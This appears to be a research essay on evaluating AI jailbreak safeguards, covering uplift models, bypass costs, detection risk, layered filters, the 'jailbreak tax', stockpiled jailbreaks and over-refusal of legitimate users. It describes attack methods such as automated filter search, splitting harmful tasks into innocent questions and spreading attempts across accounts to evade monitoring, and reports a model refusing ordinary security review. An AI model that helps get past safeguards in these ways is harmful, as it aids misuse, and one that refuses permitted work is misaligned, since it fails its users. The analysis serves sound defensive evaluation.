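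The error could also go the other way if a costly safeguard makes people give up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which attackers choose their effort in response to the defences. Once effort is costly enough, the existing defences deter them and the defender adds no more. Faster repair also deters attackers because they gain less from a successful attack. In one comparison, letting the defender invest in faster repair cut the expected time that a system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 model time units. The uplift model instead assumes that attackers spend the same amount of time however good the safeguard is. That is probably too pessimistic for criminals who want a profit, but not for a group as persistent as Aum Shinrikyo.

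Assuming that attempts are independent doesn't change the average number of successes, which is the sum of the individual chances either way. The assumption matters for the chance of several disasters in the same year, which a shared jailbreak could raise a lot. Attackers who learn from each other also have better individual chances, which the experts' curves would need to include.

Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But it could also help attackers choose a more valuable target, so that each success does more damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula in which AI can change the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each one. Its main cyber calculations let the first two vary but keep the harm per attack fixed.

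The model also assumes that attackers send a guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would an unguarded one. Brown and colleagues found that attackers don't need to use the requests an evaluator would expect. Letting the red team reword requests and start with the easiest ones partly corrects for this, but the measured evasion time will still be too long if the harmful requests in the test are much harder to get answered than the ones attackers would actually use.

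Finally, the safety case assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more than three. This might be realistic for someone who has to go back to a laboratory between answers, but not for cyberattacks in which the model does much of the work itself and the attacker could use hundreds of answers a day. Such an attacker could finish before the next daily patch, but the test would have patched the jailbreak after three answers.

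The only evidence the safety case lists for the claim that these six assumptions are conservative is "Expert assessment".

### Fast harms and guessed inputs

Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. A plan to fix the safeguards within a month doesn't help if an attacker needs only ten answers and can act on them the same afternoon. They leave such cases to future work. They also see a problem when there are many routes to the same kind of harm, because no set of requests can represent them all. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

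A more general weakness is the reliance on guessed inputs. The three-group result depends heavily on how often the most patient attackers would succeed without AI, and nobody can run the experiment that would measure this. If that rate is 5% instead of 10%, the guarded model's uplift is 0.60 points, and if it is 15%, the uplift is 0.10 points.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure uplift in studies that compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with conventional tools. Such studies could replace guesswork about individual steps, like planning an experiment. But they could hardly cover a year-long project, and their volunteers may differ from the people who would attempt one.

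Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends on the model's details. Their argument is convincing for comparing two safeguards, but less so for deciding whether to release a model. In the three-group case, a 16-week safeguard is better than an eight-week one whether the unaided chance is 5%, 10% or 15%. But with a threshold of 0.3 points, the eight-week safeguard passes if the unaided chance is 15% and fails if it is 5% or 10%.

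The baseline also changes over time, because "without the assistant" means without this assistant, and attackers can still use every other model. Suppose somebody publishes an open-weight model that raises the most patient attackers' chance from 10% to 17%. The guarded assistant then no longer gives them any uplift, but they are just as dangerous as before. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks also uses a moving baseline. On that scale, a jailbreak that reveals the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when nothing else could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to judge one developer's decision, but every developer could report falling uplift while total harm rises.

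### Later work

This kind of calculation would be useful to AI developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their safety frameworks commonly require an analysis of the remaining risk, or a safety case, once safeguards are in place. No developer appears to have published an estimate made with the uplift model, but other researchers have worked on parts of the problem.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts with the risk without AI and asks experts how AI would change each factor. It then draws many random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk for each draw. This gives a range of risks instead of a single number, which would be a clear improvement when the inputs are this uncertain. Talokar and colleagues count an attacker's plans and plot "discovery curves" that resemble evasion cost curves, but they don't estimate harm.

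Anterola and colleagues do estimate harm, and they use a single multiplier to account for how a developer releases a model. Access through a public service counts as 1, more restricted access as less than 1, and open weights possibly as more than 1. They set the multipliers themselves and say that this part of their harm model has the weakest evidence. Evasion cost curves could provide better values. In the three-group case, the safeguard leaves 0.35 of the original 2.13 points, so its multiplier would be about 0.16. But a single multiplier would not show that the most patient group keeps 70% of its uplift while the others keep none.

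Their work also shows how uncertain the other inputs are, even for cybercrime, which has the best data. They put the yearly cost of cybercrime at $500 billion, based on an estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological risks, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

Published criticism of this safety case is scarce. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) include it in a wider critique of how AI researchers use safety cases. The three come from safety assurance, whose practitioners have written such cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades. They note that none of the AI work they list has gone through formal peer review. They mainly object that AI researchers start too late, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found no problem. In aerospace, the argument also rests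 on design decisions that engineers made throughout development.

This is a little unfair to Clymer and colleagues, whose developer keeps testing for as long as the model is in use. But decisions made during training deserve more attention than they get in the safety case. For example, removing dangerous material from the training data would lower the unguarded curve, so attackers with plenty of time for evasion would get less help from the model. If it cut the most patient group's chance of success with the unguarded model from 20% to 12%, that group would add only 0.1 points of uplift, compared with 0.35 under the eight-week safeguard.

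## Why cost alone cannot rank safeguards

Which of two safeguards costs more to bypass can depend on the attacker, even when both cost estimates are correct. Comparing costs alone would avoid the many guessed inputs that the uplift model needs, but it may not show which safeguard is stronger.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

Suppose safeguard A costs $5,000 to break once and nothing after that, while safeguard B costs $500 to bypass for each request (these figures are invented). An attacker who needs three answers would pay $5,000 to get past A but only $1,500 to get past B, so A is stronger. If the attacker needs a hundred answers, A still costs $5,000 but B costs $50,000, so B is stronger. The two cost the same at ten requests.

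The attacker's budget matters as well. With $2,000, an attacker gets nothing from A and four answers from B. A is better if four answers are enough to do harm, but if the attacker needs a hundred, both safeguards stop them.

Real safeguards usually impose both kinds of cost. Anthropic says it designed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 so that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to produce. An attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones, as with B, while an expensive universal jailbreak is more like A. Even a universal jailbreak may need several tries per question. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes the automated technique that the institute announced in February 2026. When the team used it against Anthropic's classifiers, the answers to harmful biology questions scored 68% on average for technical detail, and 80% when the team kept the best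 of 50 attempts at each question.

Some attacks don't use a universal jailbreak. Brown and colleagues tested attackers who spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking questions. On 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions, this method got the right answer from GPT-5 45% of the time, compared with 19% for the best conventional jailbreak. Both methods could call the model up to twelve times per question. The attacker has to repeat that work for every new question, so we can learn little about this method from the cost of a universal jailbreak.

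The best remedy is to report a curve instead of a single cost. The evasion cost curves of Clymer and colleagues already relate effort to the number of requests fulfilled. An evaluator could read off the cost of one, ten and a hundred answers, and anyone comparing two safeguards could see where their curves cross.

### One finder, many users

If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 200 people use it, the average cost is $70 per person. But the cost may not be split evenly, because a finder who posts the jailbreak online pays the full $14,000 and everyone else pays nothing.

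How many people can use a jailbreak depends on how fast the developer fixes it. Suppose ten more people start using it each day. If the fix takes 20 days, 200 people share the cost. If it takes three days, only 30 do, and the average cost per user rises to $467. The faster fix makes the jailbreak almost seven times as expensive for each user, but no harder to find.

There seem to be no public measurements of how far jailbreaks typically spread or how long they last. AI Frontiers reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members in jailbreaking, and that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. They may do so partly because they have few other places to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign broad confidentiality agreements. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks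 from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. This is a single case, and his co-author runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers. But the article also describes developers' response times as "opaque", and developers could easily fix this by publishing them.

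A fix can also stop people who copy a jailbreak without stopping those who understand it. Timm and colleagues expected the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch them, so they adapted the underlying ideas, which still worked. A patch may restore most of the original cost for a novice with a copied prompt, but very little of it for an expert.

A finished jailbreak can also be easy to share when the method that produced it is not. Anyone could paste in a jailbreak produced by UK AISI's technique, but a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the technique, even with help. UK AISI withheld the finished jailbreaks, the code and some details, and gave its results to Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing. Both companies developed specific countermeasures. The institute still thinks improving the filters alone may not be enough,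 because the technique is a general way to search for jailbreaks, not a single jailbreak that a developer can patch.

An evaluator should therefore report the cost of finding a jailbreak separately from the cost of using a copy, and should also report the time from first report to repair. Barton-Cooper and his coauthor propose an independent clearing house that would publish repair times for each model. Software security has had a similar body since 1988, an American centre called CERT/CC that passes reports of flaws to the companies affected and coordinates the fixes. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

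### Equal cost, unequal risk of getting caught

Running the automated technique against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 cost only about $210, but it took 800,000 queries, which UK AISI ran on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. UK AISI says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts.

Bans could easily have become the largest cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter flags half of the queries, OpenAI closes an account after 100 flags, and a replacement account costs $5. The attacker would need 4,000 accounts, which would cost $20,000, almost a hundred times the $210 bill for queries. A developer with the same filter but no bans would also measure a cost of $210, but for that developer the figure would be about right.

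Some attackers worry more about being caught than about the expense. Suppose two safeguards each cost $1,000 to bypass. The first takes 20 attempts at $50 each, and the second takes 2,000 attempts at 50 cents each. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of leading investigators to the attacker, the chance of finishing undetected is 0.998^20, or about 96%, for the first safeguard and 0.998^2000, or about 2%, for the second. This assumes the attempts are independent. An attacker could reduce the risk of being caught by spreading the attempts over many accounts, and the developer could increase it by reviewing an account's full history after its first alarm.

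The method of attack also affects the risk. With the same limit on calls to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the conventional jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues tested gave the right answer 67% of the time, and their own method of spreading a task over harmless-looking questions did so 66% of the time. But the harmless-looking questions were much harder to identify as misuse when examined one at a time. The team got promising results from monitoring a user's past requests together, and the institute also recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

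To measure detection, a red team would ideally work from ordinary accounts, without the developer's monitoring staff knowing which ones. The evaluator could then report how often the staff noticed, how far the attack had got by then, and how they responded. The response matters because a closed account costs the attacker only a few dollars, while a report to the police could end the project.

### Layers that fail together

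Adding up the effort needed to bypass each safeguard can give the wrong total for a model that has several. The total also depends on whether the safeguards share blind spots and whether the attacker can work on them separately. Suppose a model has three filters, and each lets through one candidate jailbreak in a hundred. If all three have the same blind spot, any candidate that passes one will pass the others, and the attacker needs about 100 tries. If the attacker can beat the filters one at a time and combine the results, it takes about 300. If the filters fail independently and the attacker learns only whether a candidate got through all three, it takes about a million. Tests of each filter alone would give the same result in all three cases.

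The attack on the Anthropic and OpenAI filters shows how little one layer of safeguards can add to an attacker's cost. The automated search targeted only the filters. To get past the models' own refusals, UK AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the filters. Almost all of the cost therefore came from bypassing the filters. If a developer had estimated the cost of bypassing refusal training and filtering separately and multiplied the two, the result would have been far too high.

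Evaluators should attack the complete system first, then repeat the test with each layer switched off in turn. If removing a layer barely reduces the cost of a bypass, that layer adds little against that kind of attack, though it may still help against others. Layers that work in different ways are probably less likely to fail together. Timm and colleagues recommend combining filters that read text with monitors that read the model's internal signals, which they think can be harder to fool. The same test could show whether the two kinds miss different attacks.

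### What the answers are worth afterwards

A jailbroken model may answer every question and get many of them wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss, which is hard to do with real weapons questions because few people can judge the answers. The researchers instead took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, for example by training them to. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

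jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

A model that normally gets 80% of its answers right but only 60% when jailbroken has a tax of 25%. The calculation includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

The loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked. On mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful, two attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Ranking these jailbreaks by success rate, or safeguards by the cost of the first answer, would miss this loss.

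A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the tax shrinks in more capable models. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models with five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could think for as long as possible. The institute's automated technique reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On three Claude models, it also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest filter.

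Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies may have measured different kinds of damage. In the earlier study, the most harmful attacks had another AI model rewrite the prompt, which can confuse the question and lose information that even a better model can't recover. In the later one, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid an intact question in a code, and the stronger models were better at deciphering it.

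Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work, too. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

Small losses can also add up over a long project. In another invented example, a project has 20 steps, the unguarded model gets each one right 90% of the time, and the attacker can't spot mistakes. All 20 steps come out right 12% of the time. A tax of 7.7% lowers this to about 2.5%, while a tax of 2% lowers it only to about 8%.

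Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. This seems right, and the advice is more convincing coming from a company that would benefit from the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested only one company's models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past its current filters. But an attacker can choose the jailbreak with the lowest tax, and the one that did best against the filters was also among the least damaging to the answers. Evaluators should measure the tax for the jailbreak whose cost they report, on tasks as long as those an attacker would face.

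### Jailbreaks that attackers are saving

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker uses a jailbreak as soon as they have one. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a patient attacker might do better to keep a jailbreak secret until a more capable model comes out.

Its model has two parts. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months, because the developer may improve its filters or somebody else may find and report the same weakness. Meanwhile, the capability of the best models doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A jailbreak worth $100 now is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using it now, is:

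U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2 / h per month. The second grows at a rate of 1 / (τ + Δ), which is fast at first and then slows. The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal, which gives:

best wait = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The post sets τ to 4.3 months, which it gives as the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, according to the research organisation METR. With an invented half-life of 12 months for the jailbreak, the best wait is 17.3 − 4.3, or 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working, but it is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting increases its expected value by about 90%. With a half-life of six months, the best wait falls to 4.4 months and the gain to about 22%. If the half-life is below three months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak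 immediately.

If attackers behave like this, the jailbreaks that developers see in use or in public collections are not the best ones that exist. A safeguard might appear to cost $14,000 to bypass when someone already has a finished jailbreak for it and is waiting to use it. A red team's own search avoids only part of this problem, because the team can't include techniques that their owners have kept secret. FAR.AI, for example, built its toolkit largely from public techniques.

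The model depends on strong assumptions, and the post offers no evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. Nobody knows the half-life of a stockpiled jailbreak. The post mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws typically survive for about five years, but a jailbreak also has to survive the replacement of the AI model it was made for. The model also assumes that the attacker will still be free and interested when the time comes to use the jailbreak. If there is a 50% chance each year that they won't be, the effective half-life drops from 12 months to six, and the best wait drops from 13 months to 4.4.

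The biggest problem with the post's model is that it bases a jailbreak's value on what the guarded AI can do, rather than on how much better that AI is than the alternatives. Suppose free open-weight models stay a fixed number of months behind the guarded AI. By the post's rule, the difference in value between them stays constant, because it always equals the same number of doublings. The jailbreak therefore doesn't become more valuable with time, and the attacker should use it at once. Saving jailbreaks makes more sense for attackers who expect a sudden jump in ability, or who need an ability that open-weight models lack.

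Evaluators can't measure what attackers are hiding, but they can test how quickly jailbreaks stop working. They could keep a set of working jailbreaks private and try them on each new model. The results would give an estimate of h, and evaluators could then report each measured price with a warning about how long a secret jailbreak might last.

### Who else pays

If a model refuses every question about biology, an attacker can't get help with biology from it at any price. Ranking safeguards by cost alone would put this model first, even though it would be useless to biologists.

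Less extreme safeguards have the same problem. Two filters that each cost $10,000 to bypass would rank equally on cost, even if one refuses 1 in 1,000 legitimate biology questions and the other refuses 1 in 50. If scientists ask a million such questions a month, the first filter refuses 1,000 of them and the second refuses 20,000.

Security work provides a real example. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an article in The Atlantic about the report that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. According to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems, but helped after the researchers reworded the request and did some further work by hand. If she is right, the refusal hindered anyone who asked plainly and delayed a determined user by a few minutes.

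After the suspension, Anthropic brought Fable back with stricter filters. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model has a wider "safety margin" than earlier ones, so it can block requests that the filters can't confidently classify as safe. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says the margin now covers clearly benign uses and will probably frustrate users.

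Better detection has drawbacks of its own. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic says this "carries real costs for us with customers", and SC Media quotes a warning that organisations in regulated industries need to check whether the retention policy fits their legal obligations. A hospital might have to do without the model because of that policy, however rarely the filters refuse requests.

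The developer pays for staff and computing too. According to @IT's *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic drew people from several teams and doubled the number working on safeguards in the month or so before Fable's launch. Those people would otherwise have done other work, which might also have made the model safer.

A fair test would measure both the cost of bypassing a safeguard and how often it refuses legitimate requests, using the same settings for each, because a developer can usually improve one figure by making the other worse. Working biologists and security specialists should supply the legitimate requests. An evaluator could then compare what two safeguards cost to bypass when both refuse the same share of those requests.

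### When the price becomes a target

Publishing what it costs to bypass a safeguard gives developers a reason to raise that cost, and the easiest way to do so may be to block the specific attacks used in the test. Timm and colleagues sent developers an unredacted version of their report before publication so that the developers could correct errors and improve their safeguards. This was responsible because the jailbreaks worked, but the next round of the same test will partly measure how well each developer has studied the previous round.

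A developer that blocks every combination of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks has made some real progress, because it has stopped many of the attacks an amateur could find online. How much more it has stopped depends on whether the fix also works on similar attacks that weren't in the report.

Testing with a second set of attacks that the developer hasn't seen would show whether an update made a safeguard harder to bypass in general or only blocked the published attacks. Suppose a bypass costs $200 with the published attacks and $300 with the secret set (invented figures). After an update, $14,000 of searching with the published attacks finds nothing, but the secret set still finds a jailbreak for $350. The update has raised the developer's score seventyfold but the cost to a new attacker by only about a sixth. If the cost with the secret set had risen to $10,000, the improvement would be mostly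 real.

Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, and each one loses its value once the developer has seen the results. FAR.AI plans to revise its test as new attacks appear, which should help. Using several independent red teams would help more, because a developer can't easily prepare for all of them.

### What to report in place of a ranking

Some frameworks already give a jailbreak several scores. The scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others scores capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability (Quartz, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale is similar. Both also give each jailbreak one overall rating, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 on Anthropic's scale (IT Brief New Zealand) and from low to critical on the Forum's (Tom's Hardware). This rating is not much use for comparing safeguards, because two very different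 jailbreaks can get the same one. Neither scale also covers repair time or how many legitimate users a safeguard blocks.

The table shows what a fuller comparison of safeguards A and B might look like. All the figures are invented.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's cost for 3 answers (likely range) | $5,000 ($2,000–12,000) | $1,500 ($900–2,700) |
| Expert's cost for 100 answers (likely range) | $5,000 ($2,000–12,000) | $50,000 ($30,000–90,000) |
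| Novice's cost for 3 answers | none found in $20,000 of searching | $6,000 |
| Cost for 100 answers if 200 people share the bypass | $25 each | $50,000 each; nothing to share |
| Chance of detection before the 100th answer | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy lost after the bypass | 2% | 30% |
| Time from report to repair | 3 days | 5 weeks |
| Legitimate biology questions refused | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Cost for 3 answers with attacks the developer hasn't seen | $4,000 | $1,400 |

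A is better for scientists and against attackers who need only a few answers, while B is better against a patient group that needs a hundred. Because neither safeguard does at least as well as the other in every row, an evaluator can't rank them without deciding which attackers matter most and how many refusals to accept to stop them.
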